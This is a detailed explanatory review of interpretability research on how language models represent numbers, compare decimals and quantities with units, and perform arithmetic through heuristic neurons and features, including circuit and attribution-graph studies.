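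To explain why eight heads succeed and seven fail, Sandoval used a sparse autoencoder to split layer 10's activations into features. On this account, a correct comparison needs five particular features, and each even-numbered head contributes to two or three of them. Any eight of these heads cover all five features, while seven are only guaranteed to cover four. But some sets of seven should still cover all five, so the repair should work for some sets of seven rather than for none.

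No one appears to have published an independent replication of the even-head result. Sandoval's paper links to the code, but the link for the stored activations still contains the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". Sandoval says it is an open question whether the pattern holds in other models. The circuits researchers have traced in two older models show no sign of it.

The better known of these is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model unfinished sentences, such as one about a war that lasted from 1732 "to the year 17", and looked at which two digits it predicted next. On average, years after the starting year received 81.7 percentage points more probability than the rest. The circuit alone kept 89.5% of this difference. In this circuit, seven attention heads copy the starting year to the end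 of the sentence, and MLPs in the last four layers raise the scores of later years.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) identifies five attention heads, three even-numbered and two odd-numbered, that matter specifically for comparing numbers in Pythia-160M, another small model. It also identifies part of the MLPs in the last two layers. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) splits heads and MLPs into separate directions, using Hanna's task among others, and finds overlapping functions within individual heads. This overlap makes it harder to assign a whole head, let alone half the heads in a layer, to number comparison.

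### Digits and magnitudes

Sandoval started from the proposal that models store each digit of a number separately, rather than storing the number as a magnitude, like a point on a line. Levy and Geva (2024) argue for this in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for whole numbers up to 2,000, keeping back 200 numbers for testing. Probes that read each digit separately, as a position on a circle, recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes for the number as a whole succeeded less than 1% of the time.

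The result is more striking for Llama than for Mistral. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, but Llama's encodes every number below 1,000 as one token, so Llama must have learned the digits of these numbers from how numbers appear in text.

Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses this representation. Given "375 + 0 =", Llama answers 375. They reversed the part of the activation that encodes the tens digit, which should move the 7 halfway round the circle to 2 and produce the answer 325. Across all numbers below 1,000, such edits gave exactly the intended answer 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. Editing the number along a single line gave the intended answer less than 1% of the time. The digit representation therefore influences the answer, but many edits failed, so the model may also use other representations, as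 Levy and Geva acknowledge.

A model that compares magnitudes should make fewer errors comparing 121 with 171 than 121 with 122, because 121 and 171 are further apart. If it stores digits separately, it can be as likely to get the hundreds digit wrong as the units digit. Levy and Geva asked Llama to compare pairs of numbers that differed in only one digit. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds, where the numbers were furthest apart.

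Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers and left fractions to future work, but their result suggests one way the 9.11 error could arise. In Llama, the digits after the decimal point in 9.11 form the single token "11". If the model compares 11 and 8 digit by digit from the right, as whole numbers are aligned, 11 is larger because it has a tens digit and 8 does not. Decimals should be aligned from the left, so that 8 is compared with the first 1 and 9.8 is larger. However, a model that stored eleven and eight as plain magnitudes would make the same mistake, so the 9.11 error is not itself evidence that models represent digits separately.

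There is also evidence that models use magnitudes when they compare numbers. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces a comparison in which the model encodes each number's size along a single direction. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to where it is needed, and changing the activation along that direction changes the outcome. The paper makes this claim only for comparison and allows that addition may use a more complex representation. A model could hold both forms and use different ones for different tasks.

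A model's internal estimates of magnitude can be too imprecise for comparing numbers of similar size. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained probes to estimate the size of each number in a prompt and then compared the estimates. Accuracy declined once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and it was no better than guessing when they were within about 15%, as are 9.8 and 9.11, which differ by less than 8%. Probes trained to identify the larger number directly usually did better, and much better in four of the seven open models. Those models seem to work out the comparison internally, in a form more reliable than separate estimates of the two sizes.

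When judging how similar two numbers are, models also treat them as both quantities and strings of characters. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) accounts for these judgments with a combination of numerical distance and string edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn one number into the other. By edit distance, 121 is as close to 921 as it is to 122.

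### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Units make comparison harder because the larger number can belong to the smaller quantity. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, five from Qwen3 and two from Olmo 3. The questions covered lengths and masses in metric units, lengths in imperial units, and mixtures of the two systems, with numbers from 0.001 to 10,000.

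They measured how close each comparison was with a margin:

margin = log(first number) − log(second number) + log(first unit) − log(second unit)

The logarithms are to base 10, and each unit is expressed in a common base unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with metres as the base unit, the numbers contribute log 110 − log 1.2, or about 1.96, and the units contribute log 0.01 − log 1, or −2. The margin is their sum, about −0.04, which is negative because the second quantity, 1.2 m, is larger.

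Accuracy was high when the margin was far from zero and fell sharply near it. This alone does not show that the models use heuristics, since a model that converted both lengths to metres slightly inaccurately would also fail when the lengths were close. To distinguish these explanations, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other and used formulas to predict this preference from different sets of cues. They fitted each formula to 20,000 questions and tested it on 5,000 others. The table shows the share of the variation in preference that the formulas explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Close questions are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, where the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

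| Cues in the formula | All questions | Close questions |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Rough size of each quantity in a common unit | 0.713 | 0.027 |
| Exact difference between numbers and between units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All the heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

On close questions, which number was larger and which unit was larger predicted the model's choice far better than the correct answer did. A model that used only these two cues would choose the same side when comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m as when comparing 130 cm with 1.2 m, because in both pairs the first number is larger and the second unit is larger. One of those choices must be wrong, since 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m and 130 cm is longer.

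The two cues behind the 0.763 carry the same information on close questions. When two quantities in different units are nearly equal, the one with the larger number must have the smaller unit, and the model's choice mostly follows which quantity that is. Some of this may also come from how the team measured preference, as the average log probability of the tokens in each answer. "110 cm" and "1.2 m" have different numbers of digits, and a model may assign higher probability to copying one kind of string, regardless of which length is greater.

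Sasaki and colleagues therefore also intervened on the models' activations. They used distributed alignment search, which learns which directions in the activations correspond to a chosen quantity. They took the difference between the numbers from one question and the difference between the units from another, inserted both into a third question, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. Guessing would be right half the time. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where these two differences predicted the outcome better than the alternatives in every layer they reported. One alternative, the size of each quantity on a common scale, still did better than chance. The other models and units showed the same pattern.

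This experiment shows that the model handles numbers and units separately, but an exact method could do the same. Adding the exact difference between the logarithms of the numbers to that between the logarithms of the units gives the margin, whose sign always identifies the larger quantity. A model could therefore compare quantities perfectly without converting centimetres to metres. The case for heuristics depends on the regressions, in which coarse versions of the two differences predicted the model's behaviour much better than exact ones.

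Sasaki and colleagues call a cue heuristic if a rule that used it alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. Many steps in an exact procedure meet that definition. In column addition, for instance, the units digits alone do not determine the sum. Nikankin and colleagues identified heuristics by what individual neurons respond to and what those neurons do, so the two studies may not have found the same kind of mechanism, even though both use the term "bag of heuristics".

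Sasaki and colleagues state that their analyses do not uniquely identify the mechanism or "completely rule out alternative explanations", so the models could still be doing an exact calculation. They also studied only short, immediate answers, not models that reason in writing first.

### Whether current models still make the 9.11 error

The leading models of 2026 appear to answer the original question correctly, though the evidence is informal. In *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, an undated poll on the website of the AI software company Opper, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 each answered once, and all four were right. Every model in a similar Opper poll on 9.9 and 9.12, including Claude Opus 4.7, was also right. The 9.11 question is so well known that models may have learned the answer from discussions of it. Claude Fable 5 described the confusion with version numbers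 as a common mistake.

In August 2026 Ni still listed 9.11 > 9.9 among the errors of the best models, but reported no test of that pair. Ni tested decimal comparison more generally, measuring how many digits the numbers could have before accuracy dropped below 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at or above 90% accuracy on much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.

Some models have made the opposite mistake, treating version numbers as decimals. The makers of 16x Eval, a tool for testing language models, asked "which version is bigger: 9.9 or 9.11", where 9.11 is the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and explained its answer with decimal arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11, but its explanation also treated the version numbers as decimals.

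## The study that named the bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* introduced the phrase "bag of heuristics" to research on arithmetic in October 2024. A study of a model that plays Othello used the phrase at about the same time. Nikankin and colleagues asked whether language models learn a general procedure for arithmetic or memorise answers, and concluded that they do neither. On their account, Llama 3 8B answers "226 − 68 =" with many neurons, each responding to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raising the score of the correct answer, 158. Their experiments give strong evidence that these neurons produce the answers, but weaker evidence that the neurons work as separate rules, because neurons with the same patterns could also be parts of a more orderly method, such as working digit by digit.

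### Finding the circuit

The study covers Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt was two numbers between 0 and 300, an operator and an equals sign. The answer had to fit in one token, so the largest possible answer was about 1,000 in Llama 3 and 520 in the others. Division ignored remainders, so 45 ÷ 4 = 11. The prompts contained no worked examples because the researchers wanted a circuit with only the parts that do arithmetic.

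The researchers patched one attention head or MLP at a time, for instance by running "226 − 68 =" with an activation from "21 + 17 =". In Llama 3 8B, very few heads mattered, and three of them mattered for all four operations. Each of the three copies one token's information to the equals sign. A head in layer 16 copies the first number, one in layer 15 copies the second, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. When they blocked earlier attention from bringing other information to those tokens, the circuit worked as well as before. The heads therefore seem to deliver 226 and 68 separately, and the model combines them only at the equals sign.

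Before that, the first MLP adds details about each number at its own position. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68.

Addition, subtraction and division each needed six attention heads, and their circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.96 to 0.98. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. These circuits still contained every MLP, so the scores show that most attention heads are dispensable but not which neurons compute the answer. Faithfulness scores also depend on the method of measurement. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Its score changed with the type of ablation and the number of prompts used for the averages, and one version of the circuit scored well over 100%. This is another reason not to treat the overall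 arithmetic score of 0.96 as a precise share of the model's ability.

The probes described earlier found the answer only in the later layers, which suggested that the MLPs there produce it. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) used the logit lens to find a similar pattern in an older model, the 44-layer GPT-NeoX-20B. On sums of up to 520, the right answer became a likely prediction only around layers 35 to 40, though it appeared as early as layer 26 when the sum was below 100.

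### A neuron as a key and a value

Nikankin and colleagues treated each neuron as a pair of vectors, a key and a value. The network compares the key with the residual stream, and the better they match, the more strongly the neuron fires. The value is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. If a is a neuron's activation and v its value, then

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

In Llama 3, two sets of weights together act as the key, but the sum has the same form.

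The neuron mentioned earlier, for results between 150 and 180, is number 12439 in layer 24. On "226 − 68 =", its value supports the correct answer, 158, but also 163 and 171.

The researchers patched the neurons in the later layers individually and found that few had a large effect. They then kept the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. Faithfulness remained high.

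They chose these 3,200 neurons separately for each operation. For an average pair of operations, the neurons on both lists made up 54% of all the neurons on either. Since the lists are equally long, two operations share about 70% of their neurons. The paper's claim that roughly 45% of the important neurons are unique to their operation therefore overstates the difference.

Some neurons directly promote plausible answers, like the neuron for results between 150 and 180. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and often don't promote any sensible answer. For example, one addition neuron in layer 16 fires when the first number is small, but the tokens it promotes most include 922, 169 and 322. Nikankin and colleagues call these indirect heuristics and think they supply information to later layers.

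### Five types of heuristic

After looking at plots of when neurons fired, the researchers defined five types of heuristic.

| Type | The neuron fires when | Match with 226 − 68 = 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An input or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | An input or the result leaves a given remainder | 226 leaves 0 when divided by 2 |
| Digit pattern | An input or the result has certain digits in certain places | The result ends in 8 |
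| Identical operands | Both inputs are the same | None, though 68 − 68 would match |
| Several results | The answer to a division is one of two to four numbers, such as 1, 2, 7 or 8 | None |

Some of these neurons respond to patterns that schools don't teach. One multiplication neuron in layer 30 fires for multiples of 13, and the answers it promotes most strongly, such as 585, 936 and 546, are all multiples of 13.

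A computer program then matched neurons to heuristics. With inputs from 0 to 300, for example, 4,216 subtractions have a result between 150 and 180. To test whether a neuron fit the label "result between 150 and 180", the program listed the 4,216 subtractions on which the neuron most supported the right answer, measured as its activation times the score its value gives that answer. If at least 60% of the listed subtractions had a result in that range, the neuron received the label. For labels about a single input, the program used the activation alone. A neuron could receive several labels.

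This test labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. The researchers chose the 60% threshold after estimating by hand how many neurons other thresholds would mislabel.

The 60% threshold is much stricter for some labels than for others. If a neuron fired at random, only about 9% of its list would have results between 150 and 180, so 60% is far above chance. But the first number is even in half of all subtractions, so a random neuron would score about 50% on that label, and a weak preference for even numbers could lift it to 60%. Each neuron also had many chances to match a label, because the program tested 83 remainders and could look for each in the first number, the second number and the result. It would help to know how many neurons with no influence on arithmetic would pass the same test.

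Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, applied the test to the 320 most influential addition neurons in Llama 3 8B, using only labels for single digits of the result. Only 66 neurons (about 20%) passed, so the 91% figure depends heavily on how many kinds of label researchers allow.

The neurons that failed may still be relevant. Du and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of all 320 neurons together, and it identified each digit of the answer with more than 90% accuracy. Evidently, a neuron can carry part of the information about a digit without matching any one digit well enough to be labeled.

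Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories and may have imposed their own concepts on the model. Even a correct label can be imprecise. A neuron that fires when the second number is between 105 and 205 is labelled "100 to 200", the nearest range on the list. A subtraction neuron in layer 29 is labelled "divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it favours most are all divisible by 16.

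### Removing the neurons

To test whether the labelled neurons matter, the researchers first removed one heuristic at a time by setting every neuron with that label to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not. On the problems that fit, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on the others. The researchers say they used only problems that the model had answered correctly, so it is unclear why accuracy started at 95% rather than 100%.

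Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why most answers were still right after accuracy dropped by 29 points. Some neurons do not fire on every problem that fits their label, so they contributed less than the label implies. Several heuristics also support each answer, so the others can often make up for the loss of one.

They therefore ran another experiment in which they removed several heuristics at once. For each problem, they listed the heuristics that fit its numbers and answer, and zeroed the neurons that matched them best. For 226 − 68, these would include neurons that respond to an even first number and neurons that respond to results between 150 and 180. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose heuristics did not fit the problem. Accuracy fell much further when they zeroed the matching neurons. The other three models showed the same effect, though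 it was weaker in Pythia and GPT-J than in the Llama models.

This shows that the labels are informative, since the researchers could pick out the neurons that matter for a problem from its numbers and answer alone. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use an algorithm. A neuron for results between 20 and 50 should be nearly inactive on 226 − 68, so zeroing it would change little whatever method the model uses. A model that subtracted digit by digit might also have neurons for answers ending in 8, and removing them would lower its accuracy on exactly the problems with those answers.

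In a harder test, Du and colleagues tried to change the model's answer to one they had chosen. For 120 + 16 = 136, they zeroed the 50 neurons most important for answers ending in 6. They then set the 50 most important for answers ending in 7 to their average activation on sums with those answers, and the model answered 137. Such edits produced the intended units digit 81.4% of the time and the intended tens digit 68.1% of the time, but the intended hundreds digit only 39.0% of the time, even with 100 neurons.

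The edits worked best between neighbouring digits. Changing a final 0 succeeded 98.6% of the time when the new digit was 1, 93.4% when it was 9, and only 37.4% when it was 5. This pattern fits digits arranged on a circle, where 9 is next to 0, better than it fits ten unrelated rules, one for each final digit. Du and colleagues left the circular explanation for later work.

### Why the model gets some problems wrong

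Llama 3 8B got 97% of the study's additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues considered two ways a bag of heuristics could fail. The bag might be too small, so that some problems have too few matching neurons. Or the neurons might exist but work poorly. For example, a neuron that should fire when the first number is even might not fire on 226, or might fire but give the right answer little support.

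The researchers compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the idea that the model fails because it has too few heuristics. They then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the score of the right answer. The total was slightly lower on the problems the model got wrong, and they concluded that weak support for the right answer is the main cause of the errors.

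This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. A slight difference between two groups of 50 could be due to chance. The total also covers only support for the right answer, but the model makes a mistake when another answer scores higher, so a fuller test would have measured support for that wrong answer too. Even then, if these neurons produce the answer, they must favour the right one less when the model gets it wrong, so the result shows where the failure appears rather than what causes it. Because the researchers selected the neurons using only correctly answered problems, they could also have missed neurons that mainly push the model towards mistakes.

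Du and colleagues provide some independent support. Llama 3 8B got the units digit wrong on 388 of their sums, and steering the model towards the right digit corrected 213 of them. This suggests that in more than half of these cases, the model had the neurons needed for the right answer, but their activations were wrong. Steering isn't a practical fix, because someone has to know the right digit first.

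Nikankin and colleagues suggest more broadly that better arithmetic may require "fundamental changes to training and architectures" instead of adjustments to a finished model. That does not follow from the failure analysis alone, because if the right neurons exist but respond too weakly on some problems, further training of the same kind might strengthen them.

### How the heuristics develop during training

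The developers of Pythia-6.9B saved copies of the model throughout its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. They started with the copy from step 23,000, the earliest they considered good enough at arithmetic, and examined another every 10,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000.

The final set of heuristics formed gradually. At each stage, some neurons already had their final label, and their number grew over time. Other heuristic neurons at each stage later lost their labels, but the lasting ones accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing the 25 best-matching neurons in each later layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

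Nikankin and colleagues saw no sudden change of the kind found in grokking. They argue on the project's website that this makes a separate algorithmic mechanism unlikely.

Pythia is a poor model for testing that claim, however, because it is bad at arithmetic. Its final version got 30% of additions and only 4% of subtractions right, so it cannot show how a capable model learns to subtract. It got 75% of divisions right, but half of the division problems had the answer 0. The analysis also leaves out the first 23,000 training steps, when an earlier mechanism could have formed and disappeared. Llama 3 would be a better test, but the study used Pythia because its training checkpoints are public.

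### Separate rules or parts of a digit-by-digit method

*Modular Arithmetic* offers another interpretation of the heuristic neurons. The paper sorts neurons in Llama 3 8B by which digit they track: units, tens or hundreds. A neuron that tracks the units should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, since both add 7 and 1 in the units column.

The researchers tested these groups by patching them. They ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 but gave the units group its activations from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups work independently, the answer should become 573, with only the last digit changed. For addition, the patches changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. On average, a group contained about 60% of a layer's neurons, a far larger set than the one Nikankin and colleagues selected.

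The researchers found that many of the highest-scoring neurons in each group followed heuristics. A neuron that detects even results was in the units group, and one that detects results between 900 and 999 was in the hundreds group. Both fit a digit-by-digit method, because the last digit alone determines whether a number is even, and a three-digit number is at least 900 only if it starts with 9. *Modular Arithmetic* therefore suggests that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit circuits, though it calls this evidence preliminary.

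Some heuristics depend on more than one digit. Whether a result lies between 150 and 180 depends on both the hundreds and the tens, and whether it is a multiple of 13 can't be determined from any single digit. The digit groups also don't seem to handle carries, so they don't amount to column addition. When the researchers patched the units group with activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The patch transferred the new units digit but not the carry, so another part of the model must handle carries.

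The two interpretations are therefore partly compatible. A model could compute digits in an organised way and still use overlapping rules within each column, or rules about size that apply across columns.

### Models that write one digit at a time

Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into single digits, so the results from Llama may not apply to it. *Modular Arithmetic* found a different arrangement of neurons in Gemma. Just before the model wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer, 70% to 90% of the neurons in a layer tracked the hundreds. The group that tracked the tens was large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank sharply. No neurons tracked the units. The tens group may help determine whether a carry affects the first digit.

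Newer models of this type can still prepare more than the next digit. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied sums and differences below 100 in Gemma 4 12B. In layer 43 of 48, it found 22 directions in the residual stream that control the answer just before the model starts writing it. Nine of these directions affect which digit comes next, and the output layer cannot read the other 13.

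The researchers then swapped the 13 hidden directions between problems whose answers share a first digit, such as 52 and 57. The first digit stayed the same, but in 77.6% of cases the second digit changed to match the other problem's answer. The model had therefore computed something about the second digit before writing the first. Because the answers had at most two digits, this shows preparation only one digit ahead, which agrees with the temporary tens group in Gemma 2.

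Neither result shows whether these models rely on a bag of heuristics. A neuron that favours all answers from 150 to 180 is less useful in a model that writes one digit at a time, because the first token of each of those answers is just 1.

### Symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues used only bare expressions such as "226 − 68 =" as prompts. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models to see whether the same neurons also do the arithmetic in word problems and Python code.

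Accuracy depends heavily on format, as it did when models compared 9.8 and 9.11. Llama 3 8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. For each format, the researchers ranked neurons in the later layers by their influence on the answer, and kept those that ranked highly in all three. For addition in Llama 3 8B, this left 784 neurons. The formats overlapped most in the top 50 to 100 neurons of each layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

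When the researchers replaced every other neuron in the later layers with its average value, the neurons shared between formats could reproduce nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction. This required comparing the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer from each format. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers left the attention heads and earlier layers intact throughout, so these results concern only the last stage of the calculation.

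The researchers next looked for problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Using the shared neurons among the top 50 or so in each layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. For division, the rate was about 90% when the activations came from word problems but varied more when they came from code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

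Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from its activations, not from using a different circuit. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. The successful run used the same numbers and produced the right answer, so copying activations from the neurons that write the answer may simply have copied the answer. The experiment shows that the model can use the same signal in every format, but the copied activations would hide a fault earlier in the model, such as attention heads failing to pick out the right numbers from a word problem.

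The study also applied the 60% matching test to the shared neurons in each format. The labels were less consistent across formats than the neurons themselves. Among the neurons that received a label, an average of 30.6% had exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats, ranging from 20.1% in multiplication to 53.9% in addition. Randomly shuffling the labels produced only 1% to 5%, so chance does not explain the agreement. Partial agreement was higher, with a neuron's types overlapping by 75% on average between any two formats. But about a quarter of the shared addition neurons and nearly half of the shared division neurons received no label.

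Most of the labels describe the answer rather than the numbers in the question. In Llama 3 8B, nearly four in five labels for the shared neurons on symbolic addition described the result, such as its last digit or range. A neuron that responds to "a result ending in 8" can favour 158, but the label does not describe how the network computes that 226 − 68 ends in 8. Some of that calculation must happen in the neuron's own response to its inputs or in earlier layers, and it could be orderly even if the neurons that write the answer look like a bag of separate rules.

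## An attribution graph of 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates the total roughly, another works out the last digit exactly, and only 95 fits both. When they asked the model how it got 95, however, it described the school method of carrying the one. Experiments on Haiku support the division into two paths, but the researchers' account comes from a simplified substitute for the model and may leave out steps that Haiku takes.

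### A more readable substitute for the MLP layers

The team worked with features rather than single neurons, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLP layers. Each of its 30 million features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training penalised the network for using many features at once, so only about 235 are active on an average token. Many features respond to something a person can name.

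The substitute's reconstructions of Haiku's MLP outputs had an error of about 22%. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, replacing the MLPs with features left the top prediction unchanged only about half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude easy cases. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the real and reconstructed outputs as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also reuse the attention patterns from the real run. These corrections force the substitute to give exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two calculate in the same way.

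Fixing the attention makes influence simple to measure. The input to each feature becomes a sum of separate contributions, and the contribution of feature A to feature B is

influence of A on B = activation of A × weight from A to B

B becomes active if its total input passes a threshold. This product is exact for the substitute, whereas the similar product in Transluce's attribution scores is an approximation.

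An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences for one prompt, running from the tokens through the features to the possible answers. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A program therefore removes roughly nine in ten nodes, keeping those responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

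### Plotting features over 10,000 sums

For most features, researchers have to guess the meaning from examples of text, but addition allows a more exact method. The team gave the model all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign. An operand plot shows a feature's activity on a grid, with a along one side and b along the other.

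The shape a feature makes on the grid shows what it responds to. A feature that responds when the second number is near 57 produces a band parallel to one side. A feature that responds when the total is near 92 produces a diagonal band, because a + b stays the same along a diagonal. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 produces isolated points ten squares apart.

The plot shows exactly which sums in this set make the feature fire. This matters because labels based on text alone can be wrong even for simple features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature meant "the sum ends in 5", when it actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

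### Two paths to 95

For 36 + 59, the graph contains these main steps:

| Step | Rough path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Look up a pair | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The labels on the rough path are approximate, so 59 can activate a feature for numbers near 57. The graph also has a path of intermediate precision. In the last layers, the paths combine to favour sums that end in 95, and the model answers 95.

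The model needs the middle step because of the way a feature combines its inputs. Suppose a feature tried to detect a total of 5 directly from two digits. It receives a contribution f from the first digit and s from the second, and fires when they add up to more than zero. To fire on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs

f(1) + s(4) > 0 and f(2) + s(3) > 0

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

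[f(1) + s(3)] + [f(2) + s(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature would also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which total 4 and 6. A network can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs and then grouping the pairs that have the same sum. Ameisen and colleagues call the pair detectors lookup-table features. They also examined the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt, and found that features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the detectors for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, among others.

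This part of the method is memorisation on a small scale, because there are only 100 ordered pairs of digits, compared with 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100.

### How much error the rough path can tolerate

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough path only needs to distinguish 95 from candidates such as 85 and 105. If the model picks the candidate closest to its estimate, it will be right whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 92, for example, is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. An estimate below 90 would lead to 85 and one above 100 would lead to 105, so the wrong answer would have the right last digit but be exactly ten too small or too large.

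Someone who forgot to carry the one would also answer 85, since 6 + 9 ends in 5 and 3 + 5 is 8. A model that never carries could therefore make an error that looks just like a missed carry.

Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten would not be accurate enough. It turns 36 + 59 into 40 + 60 = 100, which is midway between 95 and 105, the two nearest numbers ending in 5. Across the 100 possible pairs of last digits, rounding (with 5 rounded up) would give the right answer for 69 pairs, a tie for 10 and a wrong answer for 21. Haiku got all 10,000 sums right, so if it uses these two paths, its rough estimate must be considerably more accurate than rounding.

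The limit is unlikely to be this sharp in the real model, because features raise the scores of many answers at once rather than selecting the nearest candidate. One could test the prediction on the 18-layer research model, which has similar but less precise addition features. It got 98.6% of the sums right, which leaves about 140 mistakes. If its rough path causes them, most of those answers should be off by exactly ten.

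### Suppressing one path at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, but the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the numbers weakened the rough path but not the last-digit path.

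The answer 98 has the tens digit of the original sum and the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. This failed prediction supports Ameisen and colleagues' warning against reading much into such coincidences.

They also suppressed the lookup feature for 6 and 9, which spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers. This fits the calculation above, because five consecutive numbers include at most one ending in 5. The rest of the network had evidently narrowed the sum enough for the last digit to determine the answer.

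These experiments are good evidence that the two paths work fairly independently. It is less clear whether the experiments support the claim that the model computes with a bag of heuristics. Many of the features resemble the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found, and almost none represent the complete answer until the last layers. But Ameisen and colleagues prefer the phrase "Graph of Heuristics" because the features build on one another in a definite order.

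That order weakens the contrast with an algorithm. A complete table of digit pairs, combined with an estimate that is always less than 5 off, would correctly add any two numbers below 100. It would therefore count as an algorithm for that range, even though each part responds only to a simple pattern. This example doesn't show whether Haiku's estimate stays accurate enough on longer numbers.

### The same lookup feature in tables and citations

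The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text with no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One period began at minute 6, and the feature was active just before the model predicted the period's end at minute 45. In a column of monthly costs, the feature was active where the figure rose from $26,880 to $35,820, a step from 26 thousand to 35 thousand.

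The feature also fires in academic citations, including one to volume 36 (1995) of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, and its volume number goes up by one each year, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this citation contains five features that also appear in ordinary sums, along with features for journals that began around 1960 and journals that began in a year ending in 0.

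The researchers then replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. As in the Dallas experiment, the new answer was the one the feature's label implied. The change would be hard to explain if the model had memorised the citation.

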